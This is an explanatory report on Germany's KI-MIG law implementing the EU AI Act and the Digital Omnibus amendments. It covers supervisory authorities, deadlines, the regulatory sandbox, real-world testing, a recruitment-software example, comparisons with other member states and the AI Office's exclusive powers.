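| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that creates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
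| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Section A products, such as lifts and medical devices |

A company that uses AI only for ordinary office work has few duties today, and the Omnibus relaxed one of them. The original AI Act required companies to ensure their staff had sufficient AI skills. The Parliament and the Council of the EU considered this too burdensome, especially for smaller firms, so companies now only have to help their staff develop these skills. A short course on the tools employees use is probably enough.

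The bans that began on 2 December 2026 apply to makers of apps for fake nude pictures and can also apply to providers of ordinary image generators. Such a provider breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly create such pictures with its generator and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, such as filters. A company that uses someone else's generator breaks the law only if it sets out to create such pictures.

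Providers of generative AI also have to mark its output in a machine-readable way. For systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, they had until 2 December to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended articles.

High-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption helps manufacturers whose products rarely change more than software companies that rebuild their products every year.

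### What the KI-MIG adds

The government presented the KI-MIG as a one-to-one implementation of EU law that costs business nothing. Apart from the fines, four provisions affect companies directly and can be used to test this claim.

Section 20 creates a register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as software that performs safety functions in a power grid or waterworks. Providers must register themselves and their system with the Network Agency before they sell it or put it into service. Most other Annex III systems go into a largely public EU database, but Article 49(5) of the AI Act requires national registration for infrastructure. The German register is not public, presumably because a list of such systems could help attackers. The agency may share entries only with the responsible supervisors, the Commission and other bodies named in the AI Act.

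Article 49(5) doesn't specify who has to register. Under the rules for the EU database, public bodies are the only users that have to register. The Bundestag's lead committee followed those rules and required only federal bodies to register as users. A private grid operator that buys a system does not have to register it, so the register will show which systems are on the market, but not which power companies use them. If a system turned out to have a dangerous fault, the agency would have to ask the provider for a list of customers.

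Providers' duty to register under Section 20 very probably begins on 2 December 2027. The section has no starting date of its own, so read literally, it might already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until that date.

Section 18 deals with companies that close. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation and certain other records for ten years, and leaves it to the member states to ensure that authorities can still get them if the provider goes out of business. In Germany, the duty to keep these records available passes to the person winding up the company. The same applies when a non-EU provider's authorised representative in Germany closes down. The section does not specify who pays for storage once the company has no money left, so a liquidator should set money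 aside for this before distributing the remaining assets.

The third provision extends the Whistleblower Protection Act to breaches of the AI Act, as Article 87 of the AI Act requires. If an engineer reports that her employer falsified tests for bias, the employer may not dismiss or otherwise punish her for it. Companies with at least 50 employees generally need an internal reporting office under the whistleblower law, and that office now has to handle reports about AI. Employees can already report banned practices, although the high-risk duties have not yet begun.

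Germany chose the rules on BaFin's costs itself; the AI Act doesn't require them. BaFin charges a firm directly for inspecting its AI and for taking measures if the firm fails to correct a breach. Under the amendment in the Bundesgesetzblatt, it recovers its other AI costs through the general levies on the firms it supervises, with one account for insurers and another for banks and other financial firms. A small bank that doesn't use AI apparently has to contribute as well.

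In DIHK's *Stellungnahme* (2026), the chambers of commerce argued that these charges clearly contradict the government's claim that business faces no extra costs. They suggested a cap, at least in the early years, to protect smaller firms, but parliament did not add one. They also pointed out that the cost of complying with EU duties depends largely on national rules, for example because companies have to navigate a complicated system of authorities.

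The government's claim is right about the AI systems themselves. None of these provisions requires a German provider to test its software more thoroughly than a French competitor must. But the law costs financial firms money, and the chambers' argument about the system of authorities is plausible for other companies too.

The AI Act allows member states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI. This is Article 2(11) in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have a say when an employer introduces software that can monitor staff or uses AI to draw up criteria for hiring. The KI-MIG does not change these rights.

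### Advice from the Network Agency

Companies can already use the agency's AI Service Desk. It offers the online tool for estimating risk, information on European guidelines and codes of practice, and help with training staff, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. Companies remain responsible for classifying their systems correctly.

Under section 12, public bodies, but not companies, can ask the agency whether a particular program counts as AI or as high-risk. The responsible ministry first has to reach an agreement with the agency and cover the costs and staff. DIHK argued that the government evidently considered individual advice necessary and should therefore offer it to companies too.

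Kilian wanted the law to create a confidential procedure for companies to discuss unfinished products with the agency. They could then adapt a design early, instead of discovering just before launch that the product doesn't meet the requirements. Parliament adopted neither proposal.

Companies may still benefit indirectly, because the agency has to publish the main reasons for its advice to public bodies. If it explains why a city's software for sorting job applications is high-risk, makers of similar software can use the explanation. The chambers criticised section 12 for not specifying how detailed these publications will be, and wanted the agency to protect the trade secrets of the suppliers involved.

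The agency also takes part in writing technical standards. A provider that follows the official European standards can generally presume that its system meets the requirements they cover, which especially helps companies without a legal department. But Kilian reported in March 2026 that about 35 standards were still in development and that a full set often costs a four- or five-figure sum. He wrote that fees, travel and specialist staff time in effect keep small companies off the committees that write the standards. He wanted the agency to help these companies take part and the government to press for free access to the standards. Section 12 only requires the agency to take part itself.

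### The regulatory sandbox

A company in the sandbox works to a plan it has agreed with the agency. At the end it receives a report that it can use as evidence that its system complies with the AI Act. If the company follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act during the project, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

The AI Act gives small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, priority access to the sandbox. Section 13 of the KI-MIG extends this priority to universities, research institutions and their spin-offs if the sandbox helps an AI system from applied research reach the EU market more easily or sooner. The chambers feared that small companies could lose out unless the agency also created enough places.

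The responsible data protection authority also takes part and assesses whether a project may reuse personal data collected for another purpose, which the AI Act allows in sandboxes for certain projects in the public interest. KI Bundesverband (2026) considered its involvement very important for small companies, because they could get guidance from both authorities while testing systems that process personal data.

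The sandbox was not running when the KI-MIG took effect. The agency said in its announcement of 29 July 2026 that the sandbox still had to be set up, and it is unclear whether any company has been able to join since.

KI Bundesverband and Kilian had expected the sandbox by 2 August 2026, the original deadline in Article 57 of the AI Act. The Omnibus agreement moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reveals Enforcement Fragmentation Risk*, a blog article from May 2026. Section 13 of the KI-MIG sets no date of its own and refers to Article 57, so the postponement applies in Germany without any change to the law. If the agency waits until the new deadline to open the sandbox, only four months will remain before the Annex III duties begin. Few companies could apply, complete their tests and use the final report in that time.

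The admission procedure is also unclear. KI Bundesverband criticised the lack of admission criteria and a decision deadline, and the chambers suggested that an application should count as approved if the agency doesn't answer in time. The digital ministry can still set the details without the Bundesrat's consent, within the Commission's sandbox rules.

Kilian doubted that enough companies would want to take part. He wrote that some had avoided earlier sandboxes, such as those in financial technology, because they feared attracting supervisors' attention too early. He therefore proposed a separate team at the agency, judged by how many companies complete the programme rather than how many breaches it finds. He also wanted the sandbox to admit whole companies instead of single applications, and to guide them free of charge until they complete their conformity assessment.

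The KI-MIG does not require a separate team, but section 13 does not prevent the agency from creating one. The protection against fines should already reassure some companies. But the agency can still order changes if it discovers a serious risk, so companies have some reason to fear attracting its attention.

### Tests under real conditions

Companies can also test high-risk systems outside the sandbox, for example with real job applicants. Section 14 requires them to submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority before the system goes on the market. The authority has to approve the test if it meets the conditions in Article 60 of the AI Act. For example, participants generally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last up to six months and can be extended by another six.

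The test counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days of receiving the plan. KI Bundesverband called this a strong signal against delays, and Kilian and the chambers also welcomed it. The rule is already in Article 60, but member states can require explicit approval instead. Germany chose not to, so some of the praise for the KI-MIG is deserved.

The automatic approval rule may help companies less than they hope. Section 14 refers only to "no answer" and does not specify whether a request for more documents counts as an answer. If it does, an overworked authority can prevent automatic approval by sending a short request for more documents.

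In June 2026 the Bundestag extended section 14 to AI in Section A products, because the Omnibus had extended Article 60 in the same way. Machinery is not included. The Omnibus allows member states to permit real-world tests for Section B products if they first adopt detailed rules and notify the Commission, but the KI-MIG contains no such rules.

### Who authorises the conformity assessment bodies

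Because most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, outside checks mainly concern AI in products and some biometric systems.

Under section 3, the authorities that already authorise conformity assessment bodies under each product law also do so for AI in those products. The authority for medical devices, for example, decides which bodies may check the AI in them. For cableways, the Länder choose the authority. An authorisation takes effect only if neither the Commission nor another member state objects.

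The cybersecurity office BSI authorises bodies that check biometric systems, but only until Germany designates an authority under the Cyber Resilience Act. The national accreditation body, the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle, assesses and monitors these bodies. The BSI does not certify facial recognition software itself, and it has no say over bodies that check medical devices. Providers of biometric systems can often assess their own systems if they fully apply the official European standards.

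It is unclear how many bodies in Germany are ready. No German authority had the power to authorise one under the AI Act before 29 July 2026. In March the chambers warned that late authorisations could considerably delay certification. The postponement has made the problem less urgent, but bodies for biometric systems still have only until December 2027.

The Omnibus lets a body apply for authorisation under a product law and the AI Act with a single application, where the product law provides for this. Bodies already authorised under a Section A law may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without separate authorisation under the AI Act. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin in August. The exemption helps manufacturers that want an early certificate, but bodies will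 need authorisation under the AI Act to meet demand in those last months.

Some manufacturers don't need an outside body to assess their products. The recitals of the Omnibus clarify that if a product law lets manufacturers do the assessment themselves on the basis of official standards, they can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI.

### A recruitment tool on its way to market

Suppose a company with 120 employees and annual turnover of 20 million euros is developing software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. It builds the software on a language model licensed from another firm.

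The software is high-risk. Because it profiles people, it does not qualify for the exemption for narrow preparatory tasks. A program that only converts CVs into a uniform format might not be high-risk. Its maker would have to record the reasons for that assessment and register the program in the EU database, though the Omnibus has reduced the information required. The Commission has to publish guidelines on classification, which should help in less obvious cases.

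The Network Agency supervises the company. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office generally takes over when the AI system and its underlying model come from the same corporate group, with exceptions for certain areas. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on its own model could therefore have a supervisor in Brussels, while a competitor that licenses a model deals with the agency in Bonn.

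From the start, the software may not infer applicants' emotions in video interviews, and applicants must be able to tell that a chatbot is a machine. The GDPR and German anti-discrimination law also apply.

The company also wants to check whether the ranking disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin. To do this, it may need data on their origin, which the GDPR protects strictly. The AI Act allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and with safeguards. Under the Omnibus, the company can use this exception before the high-risk duties begin, and its customers can use it too.

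If the company wants to launch the software when the high-risk duties begin, its schedule could look like this:

| Stage | Time | Main documents | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Now | Record of the intended use and risk category | None, though the Service Desk can help |
| Development | Until mid-2027 | Risk management, records on training data and bias tests, technical documentation | None, unless the company joins the sandbox |
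| Trial with a customer | Summer 2027 | Test plan, applicants' consent | Network Agency, which has 30 days to answer |
| Launch | 2 December 2027 | Declaration of conformity, CE marking, instructions for customers, entry in the EU database | No approval needed |
| After the launch | For as long as customers use the software | Logs, monitoring results, reports of serious incidents | Network Agency |

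The company carries out the conformity assessment itself. It also needs a quality management system, which sets out who is responsible for what and how the company tests and corrects its software. The AI Act originally let only very small firms use a simplified system, but the Omnibus extends this option to all small and medium-sized companies. The company may also write its technical documentation in a simplified form. If it neglects these duties, it faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its turnover, in this case 600,000 euros.

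The company could also launch the software in mid-2027, before the duties begin in December. It would not need a declaration of conformity at launch and could keep selling the same version after the duties begin. But if it later replaced the language model and the ranking then worked quite differently, this would probably be a significant change, and all the duties would apply. Large customers may also ask for the documents in their contracts regardless of the legal deadline, which would reduce the advantage of launching early.

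Customers also have duties once the high-risk rules apply. An employer has to assign trained people to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. The provider can make this easier with clear instructions and a ready-made notice for applicants.

### What businesses praise and criticise

KI Bundesverband, which represents more than 650 AI companies and experts, wanted parliament to pass the law. So did the chambers of commerce, which stressed that it should do so quickly. Companies already had to prepare for the AI Act, but there was no authority they could turn to with questions. KI Bundesverband praised the creation of a central contact point, especially for start-ups and small companies. The chambers reported that some businesses see an opportunity in strict regulation, because "AI made in Germany" or "made in Europe"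 could become a respected mark of quality.

Their main complaint concerned the many authorities. Kilian noted that this particularly affects the roughly 400 German companies that develop technology for public administration.

KI Bundesverband also criticised the overlap with data protection law. An employer that introduces recruitment software may have to assess the risks to applicants' data under the GDPR, while the software's provider documents similar risks under the AI Act. The association wanted authorities to count existing GDPR assessments towards compliance with the AI Act. The KI-MIG does not require this, and a German law could not waive EU requirements anyway. But the authorities could publish templates that companies can use for both laws, which would save small firms a lot of work.

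Kilian objected that orders with immediate effect could drive a company with only one product into insolvency. He wanted to limit them to cases of demonstrable, serious danger to financial stability or public safety, but parliament left the rule unchanged.

The chambers asked authorities to consider a warning before a company's first fine, and to impose fines only once the necessary guidelines and advice are available. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives the authorities time to provide both. Kilian also wanted the Network Agency to publish regular circulars explaining what it expects from companies, as BaFin does for banks. The Coordination and Competence Centre's recommendations on inspections cannot fully replace such circulars, because they are non-binding and mainly meant for the authorities.

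According to the SPD, authorities and companies tested the law in practice during the parliamentary process, and the new federal and Länder committee was a response to the problems they found. The chambers had also proposed a clause requiring supervisors to use their discretion to promote innovation as far as possible, but Parliament did not include it.

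## Whether Germany is following a special path

The claim that Germany is following a special path (*deutscher Sonderweg*) with the AI Act dates from April 2026. Historians use the word *Sonderweg* for the theory that Germany developed differently from its Western neighbours, so it often implies criticism. It is unclear who first applied it to the AI Act and exactly what they meant, but two disputes from that month fit the phrase.

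One dispute was about supervision. On 1 April the federal government defended its plan to divide AI supervision among many federal and Länder authorities. The same day, DIHK criticised the market surveillance rules as partly opaque. The other dispute began on 19 April, when Chancellor Merz promised in Hannover to seek an EU exemption for industrial AI.

The phrase "special path" can mean that Germany organises supervision differently from other countries, or that it wants different rules for its industry. These claims are easy to confuse because both concern AI in products and came up in the same weeks. But a country with an ordinary system of supervision could still lobby for an exemption.

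### Why the KI-MIG could not exempt industrial AI

The AI Act applies directly in Germany under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, so the German government could not have used the KI-MIG to relieve industry. Section 1 of the KI-MIG in the Bundesgesetzblatt describes the law's provisions as supplementing the AI Act.

If the Bundestag had added a sentence exempting AI in lifts from the high-risk rules, German courts would have had to disregard it, because EU law takes precedence over conflicting national law. The Court of Justice of the EU has held since 1989 that administrative authorities must disregard such national law too. A lift manufacturer that relied on the exemption would have been breaking the AI Act, and a French inspector could have ordered it to withdraw the product in France.

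It would not have worked either if the KI-MIG had named no supervisor for AI in lifts. The manufacturer's duties would have stayed the same, and Germany would have breached its duty to designate authorities. A government can make a law less effective by underfunding its inspectors, but manufacturers can hardly plan a product around weak enforcement.

Merz therefore had to seek the exemption in Brussels, and any exemption would have applied equally to every manufacturer selling in the EU, including Austrian and Spanish machine builders. In that sense, Germany asked for a change to the common rules that would particularly suit its economy, not for a special path.

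The second claim is right about Germany's position in the Council in April, when Italy was its only known ally there. But the European Parliament sided with Germany, and the machinery compromise that followed applies in all 27 member states.

### Supervision in four other states

Comparing Germany with other countries can test the claim about supervision. Spain and the Netherlands opposed Germany's position on industrial AI, Italy shared it, and many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

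The comparison is limited because several of these states set up their systems in stages. Italy's framework law left important parts to later government decrees. For Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland, the table partly shows plans from 2024 to early 2026, and it is unclear how much of these plans had become law by December 2026.

| | Lead authority | Financial supervisors | Police AI | Fines against public bodies | Legal status |
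|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | BaFin | AI Market Surveillance Chamber for federal bodies, Länder authorities for their own | No | KI-MIG in force since 29 July 2026 |
| Spain | AESIA, a specialised AI agency | Bank of Spain, insurance and securities supervisors | Data protection authority, under the draft law | No, warnings instead, under the draft law | AESIA's statute dates from 2023, the draft law from March 2025 |
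| Netherlands | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate, jointly | Central bank and financial markets authority | Data protection authority, as proposed | Unclear | Supervisors' joint recommendation of November 2024 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Bank of Italy, insurance and securities supervisors | Not settled in the framework law | Left to later decrees | Law 132/2025 in force since 10 October 2025 |
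| Ireland | A planned national AI Office | Central Bank of Ireland | Data Protection Commission, as planned | Unclear | First designations in 2025, draft law of February 2026 |

For AI in regulated products, all five countries rely mainly on the authorities that already inspect those products. This is the default under Article 74 of the AI Act, which has a similar rule for financial supervisors.

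The fragmentation that Germany's critics most often complain about therefore looks fairly ordinary. Ireland named 15 competent authorities in September 2025, and the Dutch plan also involves around ten. Spain, like Germany, uses regional inspectors, with its autonomous communities carrying out much of the inspection of industrial products. Germany probably has more AI supervisors than any of the four, but its system follows the same principle.

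Hamburg, one of the Länder, criticised the digital ministry's draft for following the default, arguing that keeping the existing authorities would prevent uniform supervision from the start. The Länder that wanted the Network Agency to supervise all product AI were therefore asking for the more unusual solution.

Germany's choice of lead authority is also within the normal range. Italy, like Germany, gave the job to an existing agency with a related task. The Netherlands plans to split it between two. Spain was the first of the five to create a specialised agency, and Ireland is planning one.

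### What is unusual about the German system

Germany differs most clearly in its choice of supervisor for AI used by the police. Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland all chose or proposed their data protection authority, the option the AI Act names. Germany created a new three-person chamber inside a network regulator, which raises doubts about its independence. The work requires both knowledge of AI and independence from the government. Germany started with a regulator that was acquiring AI staff, rather than with a body that was already independent, as the other three countries did.

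Another big difference is that Germany divides supervision between the federation and the Länder. Each Land supervises its own public bodies, a rule the German government bases on the constitution. KI Bundesverband says the bill bases this division on Article 74(8) of the AI Act. That article sets conditions for supervisors of sensitive AI and does not mention regions, so the constitution is the better explanation. Companies that sell to public bodies in Ireland or the Netherlands do not face this regional division.

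The Finance Ministry's power to take over cases against federal tax authorities has no obvious counterpart in the other four countries. This exception is small but the hardest to attribute to federalism, because the Network Agency and the ministry are both federal bodies.

Germany is at the lenient end in exempting public bodies from fines, but it is not alone. GDPR practice is a better comparison than the unfinished AI laws. Germany generally rules out GDPR fines against public authorities, and Spain usually issues warnings instead. Ireland allows fines but caps most of them at 1 million euros. The Dutch data protection authority fined the national tax administration 2.75 million euros in 2021 and 3.7 million in 2022, and Italy's authority also regularly fines public bodies.

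In a June 2026 paper, the Institut für Europäische Politik (2026), a Berlin research institute, describes the German approach as an attempt to balance coherent supervision, the federal constitutional order and the promotion of innovation. The federal order explains most of what is unusual about the result. The term "special path" fits how Germany supervises its own public authorities, especially the police, but it doesn't fit the supervision of companies well, because they face much the same kinds of authority elsewhere.

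### Which systems the AI Office supervises alone

While Germany was dividing supervision among its authorities, the EU's Digital Omnibus took supervision of certain AI systems away from all member states and gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for it. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the database Digital Policy Alert. The KI-MIG had taken effect four days earlier.

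The original AI Act already let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The text published by the Council of the EU makes this responsibility exclusive and extends it. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office is now the only supervisor in two situations:

- The system is based on a general-purpose AI model, and the same provider or companies belonging to the same undertaking developed both.
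- The system is a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, or is integrated into one.

The first rule has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI related to any product covered by Annex I, including machines and cars, and for AI in critical infrastructure. They also remain responsible for systems for the administration of justice, systems that law enforcement or border authorities provide themselves, and the finance-related systems of financial institutions. These exceptions do not apply to AI in very large platforms.

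One of the exceptions is badly worded. It covers systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". Article 74(6) only concerns finance, so a literal reading would exclude almost all police and border systems from the exception. The condition very probably applies only to the financial institutions.

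The AI Office is exclusively responsible for the provider of the system, and for a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. All other deployers remain under national supervision.

In the simplest case, a company builds a chatbot on a language model it trained itself, and the AI Office checks whether the company makes it clear to users that they are talking to a machine. If a German insurer buys the chatbot for customer service, a German authority still supervises how the insurer uses it.

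The rule on platforms applies to at least one German company, the fashion retailer Zalando. It counts as a very large online platform, a status that begins at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Office therefore supervises an AI shopping assistant built into Zalando's website, whichever model it uses. If Zalando uses AI to rank job applicants, the Network Agency would normally remain responsible, because that software is not part of the platform.

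The assessment of AI in platforms starts with the risk reports and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. The Commission needs the company's agreement to use information from a case under one of the two laws in a case under the other.

### What this takes from German authorities

The Network Agency loses the most authority. Section 2 of the KI-MIG makes it responsible unless "this law" provides otherwise, and the law contains no exception for the AI Office. A company that reads only the German statute would therefore identify the wrong supervisor in cases the Omnibus assigns to the AI Office. The Omnibus prevails because EU regulations take precedence over national law, which is also why the KI-MIG could not exempt industrial AI.

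Probably few German providers are affected, since most companies build on a model licensed from someone else. However, under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that extensively retrains a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The AI Office, rather than the Network Agency, could then supervise its finished product. The loss is much larger when measured by users, because the most popular chatbots and AI search functions come from companies with their own models.

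The Chamber also loses some supervision to the AI Office. The exception for police AI covers only systems that law enforcement authorities themselves provide, and most police forces buy their software. If a private company builds a facial recognition system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the company, and the Chamber supervises only the Federal Police's use of the system. The AI Office can also supervise AI intended to influence how people vote, because the exception for justice does not cover democratic processes.

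BaFin and the product inspectors are better protected from losing oversight to the AI Office. The inspectors continue to oversee all AI related to their products, unless it is integrated into a very large platform. BaFin continues to oversee a bank's own credit scoring system, even if the bank also built the underlying model. But if a software company develops both the model and the scoring system, the AI Office supervises the company, while BaFin supervises the bank that uses the system.

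The federal government insisted that no federal authority may supervise a Land's public bodies, but this German constitutional rule does not restrict the AI Office in Brussels. If a state university trains a general-purpose language model and offers students a chatbot based on it, the exceptions in Article 75(1) do not cover the university, so the AI Office would supervise it as a provider.

The university might even face a fine from the AI Office. Germany relies on Article 99(8) of the AI Act to exempt public bodies from fines, but the provisions on the AI Office refer only to paragraphs 3 to 7 of that article. The German exemption therefore arguably does not bind the AI Office, although lawmakers may have overlooked the point.

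### Requests, incidents and complaints

German authorities can still ask the AI Office to act. They need well-founded reasons to suspect a breach and must send the request through Germany's single point of contact, the Network Agency. A Land authority that discovers a dangerous flaw in a school's chatbot can deal with the school directly, but it has to go through the Network Agency and the AI Office to reach the chatbot's maker. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it declines.

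Before the AI Office bans or restricts a system on a country's market, it must warn that country's authority. It also passes on reports of serious incidents, but only to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company's representative is in Dublin, a report about an incident in Munich would go to the Irish authority. The Omnibus does not require the AI Office to inform Germany as well.

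People in Germany can complain to the AI Office directly. They can also complain to the Network Agency, but section 8 of the KI-MIG only regulates how the agency passes complaints to other German bodies. The agency could still turn a well-founded complaint into a request to the AI Office, though the complainant has no clear right to this.

National authorities must also give the AI Office the help it needs, and it can ask them to carry out inspections on its behalf. When an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority has to assist. The Network Agency may therefore spend staff time on cases in which it makes no decisions.

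The AI Office can also set up its own regulatory sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. A German start-up with its own model would probably apply there, because the Omnibus aims to avoid overlap with the national sandboxes. Some systems need an outside check before sale. The Commission is responsible for these checks but must entrust them to authorised conformity assessment bodies, which the provider pays directly.

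### A stricter supervisor than the German ones

Companies supervised by the AI Office face a different procedure, and some of the penalties are much higher. In Germany, a provider that ignores a request for documents risks a fine of 50,000 euros for the refusal itself. If the AI Office has ordered the documents by a formal decision, the limit is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be 60 million euros for a company with a turnover of 2 billion.

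The AI Office can impose the same fines for breaching any provision of the AI Act that applies to the company, including those for which Article 99 sets no fine. This seems to include the duty to promote AI skills among staff, which carries no fine under German supervision. So two competitors with similar products could face different penalties because one trained its own model and the other licensed someone else's.

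It can also impose penalty payments for each day a company fails to comply with an order. The limit is 5 percent of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", an unclear phrase that most likely means average daily turnover. On that reading, the limit for the same company would be about 274,000 euros a day.

As safeguards on these powers, the AI Office must present its preliminary findings before it decides, and companies can see most of its file. Companies can also offer commitments, such as retraining a biased system, and the AI Office can make these binding instead of continuing the case. The KI-MIG has no comparable provision on commitments.

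Companies can challenge the AI Office's fines before the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase them. If German law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge may check only that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may not decide whether the inspection is necessary.

This depends on staff, as it does in Germany. The lawmakers called on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent specialists to enforce the rules within a reasonable time, but the Omnibus itself provides no budget for them.

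### What the Commission has done about Germany's implementation

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened infringement proceedings against Germany over the AI Act or published an assessment of the KI-MIG. Germany missed the Act's August 2025 deadline. The Weizenbaum Institute notes that the Act also set a deadline of 2 November 2024 for member states to publish a list of the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

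Germany was not the only member state to set up its authorities late. In the recitals of the Omnibus, the EU's lawmakers cite the late establishment of national authorities, along with missing technical standards, as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, without naming any country. The EU would have found it hard to justify proceedings against Germany alone while citing delays across the member states as a reason to change the timetable.

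The threat was also weaker than for a directive. If a state fails to report how it has turned a directive into national law, the Commission can ask the Court of Justice for a financial penalty in its first lawsuit. For a duty under a regulation, the Commission can normally ask for a penalty only in a second lawsuit, if the state still does not comply after losing the first. Each lawsuit follows a formal letter and usually months of correspondence. Germany designated its authorities within a year of the deadline, probably before such a procedure could have led to a judgment.

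The Commission could still object to the content of the KI-MIG, most likely to the rules on the Chamber's independence, and next to the ban on fining public bodies. It now has little reason to sue over the law's late start, because that breach has ended, whereas these provisions remain in force.

A German court could also refer either question to the Court of Justice. The Chamber's independence could come up if a software company challenged one of the Chamber's orders. The ban on fines is less likely to reach a court this way, because a public body that isn't fined has nothing to challenge.
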